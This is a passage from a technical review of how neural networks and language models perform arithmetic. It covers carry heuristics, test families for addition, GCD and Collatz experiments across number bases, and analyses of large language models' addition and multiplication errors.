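| PAPL (weaker setting) | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The three networks are almost indistinguishable on ordinary sums. The PAPL network's accuracy fell gradually as the runs of propagating columns grew longer, from 91.4% for runs of at least four columns to 61.8% for runs of at least 12, so a single fixed window does not describe its behavior well.

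The PUMA network's errors are easier to explain. In 751 cases, it filled in the digit just above a run of propagating columns before any digit in the run. It always wrote the digit that would be correct if the carry into that column equaled the carry out of it. The two carries were equal in 441 cases, where the digit was right, and different in the other 310, where it was wrong. This rule therefore predicts both which sums the network gets wrong and which wrong digit it writes.

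The same weights made no such errors when the network started with the ones digit. Kim and No found the same effect in LLaDA-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. It failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with long carry chains when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and on none when it started from the ones. A test result therefore depends on both the weights and the method of producing the answer. Starting from the ones also makes carrying easier, as writing the answer in reverse does.

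Structured tests don't always reveal a weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer to add two numbers below 1,000, with the answers written in reverse. It got 99.99% of sums with a carry in every column right, and 98.03% of sums whose result was within two of a multiple of 1,000. The second set tests carrying harder, because a result of 1,000 usually requires a carry to pass through two columns, as in 637 + 363. But only a million pairs are possible. If the training set had a million random examples, as in their main addition experiment, it would have included about 63% of those pairs, so much of the success could be due to memorization.

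### Swapping the two numbers

A tester who cannot control the training data can still rewrite the problems. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 language models, mostly from 2024, using numbers of up to 20 digits. In one test, they swapped the two numbers and counted how often a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, this happened for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, and for Qwen2.5-7B it happened for 7,442.

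Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not follow the rules of addition. But the models also made many ordinary errors. Qwen2.5-7B got 83.0% of sums right. If its success on one order were independent of its success on the other, we would expect 0.83 × 0.17 × 50,000 ≈ 7,060 such pairs, close to the number found. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 43.3% accuracy, we would expect about 12,280. If the counts also include pairs that fail in the opposite direction, we would expect twice as many. Either way, the swap results add little evidence beyond the error rates.

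If a network gives different answers when the two numbers are swapped, at least one answer is wrong, so a network that is always right passes the test. Many heuristics also pass. For example, a window-limited adder gives the same answer in both orders because swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum of any column. The test mainly helps detect rules that treat the first number differently from the second, such as the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' models that respond to an even first number.

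### Replacing digits with symbols

Yan and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae, and the correct answer, 2122, becomes adaa. The prompt contained a full table of sums for the ten letters, instructions for carrying and two worked examples.

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
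| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 2.5% |

A model could learn the rule of addition and still do worse when letters replace digits, although Yan and colleagues argue that such a model would do equally well with any symbols. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly within its range but cannot use a table that assigns letters to digits. To pass the test, a model must both add and follow a new code reliably for many steps. Failing it is evidence that the model's skill with digits does not carry over to letters, but its procedure for digits could still be correct.

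Some of their other results support this objection. On sums of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 55.4% right when letters stood for digits but only 1.3% when digits stood for other digits. The arithmetic was the same, so most of the gap came from the choice of symbols. Training on another model's written reasoning also made Llama 3.3 70B worse at adding with digits but much better with letters. The original got 79.6% right with digits and 4.0% with letters, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 74.2% and 27.2%.

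A tester could separate the two abilities by removing the carries while keeping the letters, the table and the length of the numbers the same. The model would look up the sum of each column and write its last letter, ignoring any carry. If it did this well but failed at full addition with the same letters, the code could not be the main problem. If it failed at both, the tester would learn nothing about carrying. The tester should also run both tasks with ordinary digits, because a model may find column sums without carries unfamiliar in any notation.

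In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used a different control, keeping five sums fixed while changing the symbols. In one prompt, the words "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. They scored separately whether a model recognised the sum and whether it got the right result. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always recognised that they had to add, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered the question instead, a failure that had nothing to do with carrying.

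Another option is to train the model on the new symbols instead of introducing them in the prompt. Hu and colleagues took Llama-2-7B, which had already learned from a large amount of text, and trained it on base-9 sums with a square withheld. With ordinary digits, there was no obvious hole in its accuracy. With the letters A to I, it learned the training sums almost perfectly, but the hole returned. Apparently, the model's earlier training with digits helped it fill in the missing sums when they were written in digits but not when they were written in letters.

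### A set of tests for addition

The following tests are for a network that has learned to add numbers of up to six digits and does well on random sums. Each test is a family of similar problems, shown with one example.

| Test family | Example | Heuristic it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 412305 + 253172 = 665477 | Adding a carry because many columns in random sums receive one |
| Every column produces its own carry | 678595 + 754867 = 1433462 | Handling only a few carries in each sum |
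| One carry passes through varied columns | 372846 + 627154 = 1000000 | Working out carries from a limited window |
| The same columns, but no carry starts | 372846 + 627153 = 999999 | Carrying whenever several columns sum to 9 |
| Rows of nines | 999999 + 1 = 1000000 | Using a stored answer or a special rule for nines |
| Leading zeros | 000047 + 000038 = 000085 | Tying digit rules to fixed positions in the text |
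| Unequal lengths, in both orders | 483920 + 7 and 7 + 483920 | Matching digits from the left, which gives 1183920 |
| A digit pair withheld from one column in training | 217400 + 508300, if 7 and 8 never met in the thousands | Learning a separate table for each column |

The first seven families can be used to test a network that has already been trained, but the last requires control over training. For the third family, the tester should vary how far the carry travels, from one column to five, while keeping the numbers the same length. If the network makes no errors on 300 different sums from a family, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for that family is about 1%.

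Rows of nines are useful mainly for comparison with the third family, because a network may have seen the best-known examples in training. Dalton searched about 2.6 million public records used in the later training of the language model Olmo 3 for 98 different four-digit test sums and found only one, 9999 + 1 = 10000. Dalton also found that some sums built to have long carry chains were easier for the model than more varied sums with shorter chains. A tester has little reason to rely on the famous cases, because there are 4.5 million ways to choose the digits in six columns so that the ones column produces a carry and all the others pass it on.

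A window-limited adder with a two-column window would answer 999000 to both 372846 + 627154 and 999999 + 1, and would pass the other six families. A network that had memorized the answer to 999999 + 1 would get that sum right but could still answer 999000 to 372846 + 627154.

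## Changing the number base

Seventeen is written as 17 in decimal, 10001 in binary and 11 in base 16, but it is prime in all three. Some procedures depend only on properties like this, which don't change with the base. One is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until a division leaves no remainder. For 120,060 and 120,030, the first remainder is 30. Since 30 divides 120,030 exactly, the GCD is 30. The steps would be the same in any base.

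A rule about written digits changes with the base. Two numbers that both end in 0 share the divisor 10 in decimal, 2 in binary and 30 in base 30. Researchers can therefore train the same kind of network on the same problems in several bases and compare the mistakes. If the networks learn rules about digits, their mistakes should depend on the base. If they learn a procedure for numbers, they should eventually get the same problems right in every base, though some bases may take more training than others.

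Schoolbook addition lies somewhere in between. It works on digits, but it is correct in every base as long as the table of digit sums changes too. As with letters in place of digits, a network could have a correct algorithm for decimal addition and still fail to add in base 9. This weakens a well-known test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which asked GPT-4 and other language models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. The models did much worse than in decimal. To check that the models had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked them which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 10 comes after 8. A model can know this and still lack practice with the new table. Later models do better with unfamiliar bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in an experiment on number bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic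 and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025). Training a new network in each base avoids the problem of an unfamiliar table, because each network can learn the table for its own base.

### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the GCD of two random numbers up to a million. The table gives the best of six runs for some of the bases tested, along with the score that a simple digit rule (explained below) would get.

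| Base | Correct on random pairs | Expected from the digit rule | GCDs from 1 to 100 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.1% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 84.4% | 13 |
| 15 | 71.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 60.9% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 38 |

The base-31 network's score is weak evidence that it has learned most of the task, because always answering 1 would score almost as well. The probability that two random numbers have GCD k is 6/(π²k²), so about 61% of pairs have no common factor except 1, and GCDs from 1 to 6 account for 91% of pairs. The base-30 network gets all six of these right, so it reaches 94.7% even though it fails on 73 of the first 100 GCDs.

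Charton showed this with a test set containing about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. To make a pair with GCD k, the program picks two numbers without a common factor, each no larger than a million divided by k, and multiplies both by k. On this test, the base-30 network gets about 27% right and the base-31 network about 2%.

Almost all the answers, right and wrong, follow three rules:

- The network gives the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD.
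- It is right only if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base. In base 30 these are 2, 3 and 5, and in base 31 only 31.
- Otherwise, it answers with the largest number that divides the GCD and that it does get right as a GCD.

The GCD of the earlier pair, 120,060 and 120,030, is 30. Euclid's algorithm would give 30 in any base, but the network's output depends on the base. In binary, one number ends in two zeros and the other in one, so they share one trailing zero and the network outputs 2. In decimal, the endings 60 and 30 show that both numbers are divisible by 10, but not both by 20, 25 or 50, so it outputs 10. Reaching 30 also requires the factor of 3, which the last digits of a decimal number do not show. In base 30, both numbers end in 0 and the network correctly outputs 30. In base 31, neither does, and it outputs 1.

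The rules also predict the overall scores. In base 10, the network should be right whenever the GCD is a power of 2 times a power of 5, and the probability of that is

6/π² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + ...) = 6/π² × 4/3 × 25/24 ≈ 84.4%.

Charton's appendix uses a different formula to combine the primes and predicts 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, well above the measured 84.7% and 71.7%. Multiplying the factors, as this report does, gives a much closer match, so the evidence for the rules is stronger than the paper's own calculation suggests.

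This is unusually good evidence for a heuristic, because the heuristic accounts for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, as Brown and VanLehn required for a child's "bug". The networks' size made almost no difference to their scores. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size scored about 61%.

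### Late learning and other training data

Some networks later learned primes that do not divide the base. One network worked in base 1000, where each digit stands for three decimal digits, like the three-digit tokens of some language models. After 84 rounds of 300,000 examples each, it got 13 GCDs right, then barely improved for about 100 rounds. Between rounds 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with the GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By round 220 it got 22 GCDs right, including multiples of 3 such as 6 and 15. The rules still described its answers once 3 was added to the list of primes.

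Charton also changed the training data. In the original data, 90% of the numbers were above 100,000, so easy cases such as 6 and 9 were very rare. When the training data had as many one-digit as six-digit numbers, the count of correctly predicted GCDs rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 44 in base 31. The best network, in base 2401, reached 73. When Charton also made large GCDs more common, by making the frequency of each GCD k proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², several networks reached 91, failing only on the nine primes from 59 to 97.

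The base-31 result shows that the notation did not make the task impossible. The original data provided little training signal for learning more than the easiest divisors.

The primes that networks learned late may still have come from rules about digits. With more large GCDs in training but no change to the sizes of the numbers, the base-30 network learned 29 and 31. A base-30 number is divisible by 29 if the sum of its digits is, and by 31 if their alternating sum is, like the decimal tests for 9 and 11. The base-211 network learned 2, 3, 5 and 7, which digit sums would also reveal because all four divide 210, one less than the base. But the base-31 network learned nothing new from this change, although digit sums in that base would reveal 2, 3 and 5, so the existence of a convenient digit rule apparently doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it.

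Charton describes the process as a sieve, in which the network sorts pairs by one prime after another. Such a sieve fails on GCDs divisible by a prime that is not on its list, however long the list becomes, whereas Euclid's algorithm needs no list of primes.

A balanced test can hide failures too. When Charton made all GCDs up to 100 equally common in training, a base-1000 network eventually got 95 of them right. But it was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3. Even if it got every other pair right, it would score only about 60% on random pairs. A tester needs both balanced and random test sets, because each gives little weight to some cases that count heavily in the other.

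Balancing by answer works for GCDs because there are few common answers. Adding two ten-digit numbers can give billions of different answers, so a tester would need to balance an addition test by something else, such as the length of the longest carry chain.

### Long Collatz steps

The Collatz rule replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule u times until the result is even, and then halves it h times until the result is odd again. For 13, one application of the odd rule gives 20, and two halvings give 10 and then 5, so u = 1, h = 2 and the answer is 5. In general, the answer is

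((3/2)^u × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h.

A program would calculate this with two loops, one for each rule. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained a transformer on this task in each base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

On these scores alone, the networks appear to have learned rules about digits, as in the GCD study. But their mistakes show a different pattern. The loop lengths u and h depend on how the number ends in binary, whatever base the network reads. Numbers that end in 001 in binary have u = h = 1, for example. The networks learned to handle one group of endings after another, in the same order in every base:

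| Accuracy | Some of the bases | Binary endings added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 001 |
| 37% | 11 | 1011 |
| 55–57% | 5, 13, 19 | 1101, 00111 |
| 70–72% | 7, 21, 31 | 00101, 10011, 101111 |

A network got over 95% of numbers right if they had an ending it had learned, and less than 1% of other numbers. This explains the accuracy levels. In binary, a quarter of odd numbers end in 001, so a network that has learned only that ending has an accuracy of about 25%. Another eighth end in 1011, so learning both endings raises it to about 37.5%.

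The base-15 and base-17 networks also tended to be right and wrong on the same numbers. Each had an accuracy of about 81%. On the same 100,000 numbers, they were both right or both wrong 98% of the time, compared with about 69% if their errors had been independent.

In over 90% of the failures, the network did the right calculation with the wrong loop length. In most odd bases, the wrong answer was usually exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the right one, because the network had stopped halving too early. A network that followed the base-11 pattern would turn 13 into 10 instead of 5. In base 27, a quarter of all answers were even, although the correct answer is always odd. In even bases, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the networks nearly always gave odd answers. Their wrong answers were often close to a power of two times the right one, but differed from it by a small amount that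 made them odd. When the first loop was too long, the networks mostly answered as if u were the largest value they had learned and h were 1.

For any fixed u and h, the formula is correct for every number with those loop lengths. The networks had therefore learned something close to a correct procedure for a restricted class of inputs, much like a processor's adding circuit that works up to 64 bits. The class has a sharp boundary, and outside it the network still does the arithmetic but uses a loop length it has already learned. Looking up memorized answers cannot explain this, because there are 500 billion odd numbers up to 10^12 and the test numbers hardly overlapped with the training data.

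Like the adding circuit, the procedure can look general in random tests. The base-24 network, which scored 99.7%, was never right when the first loop had 11 or more steps. Only about one odd number in a thousand has such a long loop, but a tester can easily find more by choosing numbers that end in eleven or more 1s in binary. Charton and Narayanan accept that their networks did not learn a general algorithm. The test numbers were also no larger than those in training, so the results don't show whether the procedure would work on longer ones.

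The networks may learn the classes in the same order in every base because of how often each class occurs, rather than because of the procedures they use. Longer loops are rarer, and every base had the same kind of training data. When Charton and Narayanan made all values of u from 1 to 16 equally common in training, the odd-base networks got almost nothing right, which suggests that frequency matters. The shared order is still strong evidence against rules about the last digits, because in an odd base the last digits do not reveal the binary ending.

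No one knows how the odd-base networks find that ending. They may first convert the number to binary, so Charton and Narayanan trained separate networks to convert between bases. Most of these got less than 0.2% right, and only conversions such as base 4 to base 2 or base 12 to base 24 worked well. Darade and Thorat (2026) had more success with a smaller task in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their transformers gave a single requested digit of a number below 1,000 in bases 2 to 30, with 99.83% accuracy.

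But a network may be able to do a task as part of another even if networks trained on that task alone fail to learn it. Odd-base networks trained to give only the two loop lengths always answered 1 and 1, although networks in most of the same bases distinguished several loop lengths when they had to calculate the whole step.

### When the base makes learning harder

A correct procedure can be harder to learn in some bases than in others, so a large gap in accuracy between bases is not enough to show that a network relies on a heuristic. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz step, which gives n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. With 2,000 training numbers, the networks got 99.9% of new numbers right in base 6 but only 49% in base 8. With 64,000, they got all of them right in both bases. To reach 90% accuracy,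 they needed about 400 training numbers in base 6, 6,200 in base 8 and 7,300 in base 2.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted which bases would be easier from the way they carry. To multiply a number by 3 and add 1, one works through its digits from the right, computing 3d + c for each digit d and incoming carry c, and passes on a new carry. In base 6, the new carry depends only on d. For example, a 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, depending on whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2, and each of these contains two sixes, so the new carry is always 2. In base 8, the incoming carry can matter, because 15 contains one eight but 16 and 17 contain two. Through a row of digits for which it matters, the carry at one end of the number can affect the carry at the other.

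The same happens with any base that 3 does not divide. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the easy bases were, as expected, those that 5 divides. Base 10 needed about 470 training numbers, while base 6 needed about 10,000. Base 6 therefore had an advantage with 3n + 1 because 3 divides 6. High accuracy on numbers from the training range does not prove that any of these networks learned an algorithm, but a tester who stopped at 2,000 training numbers would have wrongly concluded that the gap between bases was permanent.

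Even within one base, notation can affect how well a network learns arithmetic. For example, base-3 addition still works if the digits are used in the order 0, 2, 1 and the carry is 2 instead of 1. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, trained small recurrent networks with many alternative carrying rules in bases 3 to 5. How well the networks learned depended closely on how simple the carry pattern was. The Neural GPU's success with decimal multiplication after training in base 4 is also consistent with notation affecting learning.

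Errors that change with the base don't always come from a heuristic either. In decimal, adding 1 to 999,999 sends a carry through every column. In base 3, 999,999 ends in 0, so adding 1 causes no carry. An adder that uses only a limited window of digits would therefore fail on different sums in the two bases, but so would a model that followed the correct column-by-column procedure and occasionally dropped a carry. A base change is most informative when a specific digit rule predicts the new wrong answers, as one did for GCDs.

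### Multiplication on a grid

Researchers can also keep the base and change how the digits are laid out. Wei argues that multiplication looks hard for neural networks mainly because researchers write the digits in a row, where the highest digit of a product can depend on digits at the other end. Wei calls this long-range dependency a "mirage" that disappears when the digits are in a suitable grid.

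The grid has a cell for the product of each pair of digits, one from each number. In binary, 3 × 3 is written 11 × 11, so the grid starts with four 1s. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, whose rows stand for the ones, twos, fours and eights. After one step, this column holds 1, 2, 1, 0. The 2 then becomes 0 and carries a 1 to the next row, giving 1, 0, 2, 0. Another carry gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary with the lowest digit first. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

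Wei's network of 321 weights repeated this step without error on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Smaller networks were less reliable. Nine of ten seeds succeeded with 161 weights, and three of ten with 81. The grid layout was not enough by itself. Wei gave the same grid to three small transformers and a Mamba network, which processes a sequence step by step. They learned to predict single steps perfectly in training but failed when they had to repeat the step on larger grids.

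The experiment is good evidence that layout affects what a network can learn. A transformer's failure to multiply numbers written in a row does not show that multiplication requires a large network or a complicated rule. But calling the dependency a mirage goes too far, because the highest digit of a product still depends on the lowest digits of the two numbers. Wei's network passes that information along in small steps, about 4,100 of them for 4,096-bit numbers. The transformers' failure on the same grid also suggests that repeating a step reliably is a large part of the difficulty.

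The result is weaker evidence about which procedure a network would learn on its own, because Wei supplied the products of the digits and the correct result of each step. Wei also tested only binary numbers, and acknowledges that the larger carries in decimal multiplication may need a more complex encoding.

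## Error patterns in large language models

A wrong answer can help show how a model calculated. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If a model answers 5679006, it has probably added 5555550 and 123456, placing the first number one column too far to the left. If it answers 678011, it has lined up the columns correctly but dropped one carry.

### Two common errors in long additions

Bie and colleagues asked language models to add pairs of random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and the instruction "Write just the answer". The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 and since succeeded by newer models. Without a code tool, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

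Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers:

- In a *misalignment error*, the model adds digits from different columns. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten columns, as in 5679006.
- In a *close-carry error*, the model makes the wrong decision about a carry when a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. In 555555 + 123456, the hundreds total 10, and a model that fails to carry from them writes 678011. The thousands total 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 689011.

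Close carries and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers.

These shares are far too high for chance. A random answer would pass the six-digit test for misalignment only about 0.002% of the time. In random sums, about 19% of columns total 9 or 10, so a model that mishandled carries equally often in every column would make about a fifth of its carry errors there. But close carries were much more common than any other carry error.

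However, the criteria are looser than the one Brown and VanLehn used for children's subtraction, because they do not require the rest of the wrong answer to match. An answer counts as a close-carry error based only on its first wrong digit.

### Three-digit tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three. It uses three-digit tokens, so other lengths leave a token of one or two digits at the end. This short token itself seems to have lowered accuracy, since the two numbers were equally long and their tokens always covered the same columns.

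The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in steps of three digits. When these models misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three columns, the width of one token. Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to use a separate token for each digit, usually shifted by one column, but they misaligned numbers more often overall.

The pattern across lengths is only a correlation, but an earlier experiment changed the tokens directly. Singh and Strouse (2024), cited by Bie and colleagues, used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right, and its accuracy improved.

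Column misalignment is weak evidence about how a model carries. If a wrong answer matches a shifted sum in six digits, the model must have added the wrong columns correctly, so its method of carrying worked for at least those digits.

### Independent slips at close carries

For close-carry errors, Bie and colleagues propose applying the formula for independent slips only to close carries instead of to all columns. If each of n close carries goes wrong with probability p and nothing else does, the answer is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, the probability of a correct answer is 74% for 15 close carries and 68% for 19, the average number of close carries in a 100-digit sum.

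The formula also predicts where the first error will be. If close carries are counted from the left, the probability that a model gets the first i right and the next one wrong is p(1 − p)^i. To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They kept only the answers that were correct or had a close-carry error, and chose p to match each model's overall error rate. Gemma 3 27B's first errors fell very nearly where the formula predicts. The match was rougher for other models, several of which made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

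Bie and colleagues conclude that language models add using error-prone strategies rather than a reliable method. But we would also expect independent errors from a correct procedure that occasionally goes wrong when a total is close to 10.

A heuristic that makes no random slips can produce almost the same pattern. A window-limited adder that looks two columns to the right would fail at about one close carry in 40, and would get about 70% of sums with 15 close carries right. Whether it fails at a given close carry depends on the nearby digits, which are nearly independent from one place to the next in random sums, so its first errors would be spread out much like random slips. This adder can't be the whole explanation, because it only drops carries, whereas the language models also wrongly added them. A heuristic that sometimes guesses "carry" could make both errors.

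A tester could put the same few columns into many different sums to find out whether a model's carry errors come from a fixed rule that looks only at those columns or from random slips in a correct procedure. A fixed rule will get the same carry wrong every time. Random slips will affect it only occasionally, and no more often than other close carries.

### Noise that builds up with length

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also attribute errors to noise, but find that independent errors at each output token do not fit their results well. They propose that small errors in attention build up over the whole problem, and that the model writes a wrong token once the combined error passes a threshold.

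In their formula, the combined error has q components. Each follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to c, the length of the problem. The answer is correct if the sum of the squared components stays below the threshold. A second parameter, r, measures how large the noise is relative to the threshold. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)).

With r = 0.004, this is close to the curves that fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition. The table compares it with independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy for ten digits:

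| Digits in each number | Independent slips | Noise that builds up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| 40 | 71.0% | 14.5% |

If noise builds up in this way, accuracy can collapse over a fairly short range of lengths even though the model attempts a correct procedure throughout. This does not contradict the results of Bie and colleagues, because they held the number of close carries fixed and left out other errors, while Raju and Netrapalli varied the length and counted every wrong answer, including any misaligned ones.

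Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and let the models reason before answering. The formula fit nearly all the results, including those from tasks whose prompts spelled out an algorithm. They take this as evidence that the models fail on long problems because of accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. The formula has two adjustable parameters for each model and task, which weakens this evidence. A different assumption about how the errors add up, with the width growing as the square root of c, fit about equally well.

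The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the formula failed completely. When the researchers told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs, carry, and reverse the result, its accuracy followed the formula. They suspect that it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would mean that it was not running a single addition algorithm with noise.

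The instructions also made a large difference to DeepSeek R1. According to the fitted parameters, it would get about 45% of 20-digit sums right when simply asked to add, and about 95% when told the steps. The model could carry out a correct procedure fairly reliably, but when left to choose its own method, it either used a different one or carried out the same one much less reliably.

### Looking one column ahead

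Baeumel and colleagues attribute errors to a heuristic rather than noise. The heuristic looks ahead only one column to predict the carry, and guesses when that column's digits don't determine it. It is less reliable when there are more numbers to add, because the carry into that column can take more values. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 3, so the heuristic has to guess whenever the column's digit sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits sum to 28. Depending on the carry from the ones, the total could be anywhere from 28 to 31, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

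As it did for two numbers, the paper treats all possible column sums as equally common. With random digits, it is the last digit of the sum that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. For k numbers, up to ten, the rule guesses in (k − 1)/10 of cases and gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is

1 − (k − 1)/20.

The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit, without a worked example in the prompt:

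| Numbers added | Paper's prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |

The rule predicts the general decline but overestimates accuracy when there are many numbers. Baeumel and colleagues report a closer match when the prompt included a worked example, and suggest that the models had seen few long lists of numbers in training.

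Sums chosen for their carries provide a more direct test. When the tens digits of two numbers did not sum to 9, both models got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When they did sum to 9, accuracy dropped:

- With a carry from the ones, as in 246 + 155, Mistral got 77% right and Gemma 81%.
- With no carry from the ones, as in 256 + 142, Mistral got 71% right and Gemma 86%.

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer of them than it predicts. Random guessing would give 50%, and with 100 sums in each set, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The models must therefore have had some information about the ones column when they wrote the hundreds digit. At that point, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity, could identify the ones digit of the answer with up to 24% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.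 This is consistent with a weak signal from the ones column.

Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, made almost no errors on three-digit sums when a carry started two columns away, because it produced the whole answer at once. On six-digit sums, it had to write the first three digits before the last three, and the errors appeared at the boundary between the tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started two columns away, as in 111382 + 111634.

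### A carry estimated with noise

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that allows for such partial information, in which a model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down. The potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the ones to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

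Without noise, this method always gives the correct carry. With noise, the model is most likely to make an error when the potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were common when the potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two whole numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the results best.

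For two numbers, a close carry is exactly a case where the potential is between 0.9 and 1.1. The three explanations therefore predict errors in much the same places, but they differ on which of these sums should be hardest. The table shows how often each would get the hundreds digit wrong. The tens digits are always 4 and 5, and only the ones change:

| Sum | Carry potential | One-column lookahead | Noisy estimate | Correct procedure with 2% slips |
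|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 142 + 253 | 0.95 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 144 + 254 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% | 2% |
| 149 + 259 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% | 2% |

Averages can hide these differences. With noise of 0.05, the estimate would be right about 69% of the time on sums like 246 + 155 and 76% on sums like 256 + 142. Mistral's and Gemma's scores are closer to these figures than to the 50% expected from guessing, although the noise level comes from a different model and a harder task. The error curve for Qwen3-4B doesn't distinguish the estimate from a one-column lookahead either, since the lookahead would also make its errors when the potential is fairly close to a whole number. A tester would need to report error rates for each combination of the next two columns.

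If the noisy estimate is the right explanation, "an algorithm with slips" would be too favorable a description. The potential for the first digit is exactly 1 in 9999 + 1 and 0.9999 in 9999 + 0. Noise of 0.05 is much larger than that difference, so the model would have to guess in both cases, even with longer runs of nines. A method that is correct with unlimited precision therefore behaves in practice like a heuristic that uses only the next column or two. Schoolbook addition doesn't need this precision, because it determines each carry before moving on to the next column.

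Wen and colleagues found that the carry was the weak point in Qwen3-4B. The model got 86.3% of digits right. Combining the true carry with the column sum that a probe read from the model's internal activity raised this to 96.0%, while combining the true column sum with a probe's estimate of the carry raised it to 90.5%. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so tracing how the model handles carries requires changing its internal activity as well as reading it.

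### Multiplication errors that keep digits odd or even

Multiplication errors look different. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had to answer at once. The table gives the results, published in October 2026. The middle column shows how often a wrong tens digit was still odd when the correct digit was odd, or even when it was even:

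| Model | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
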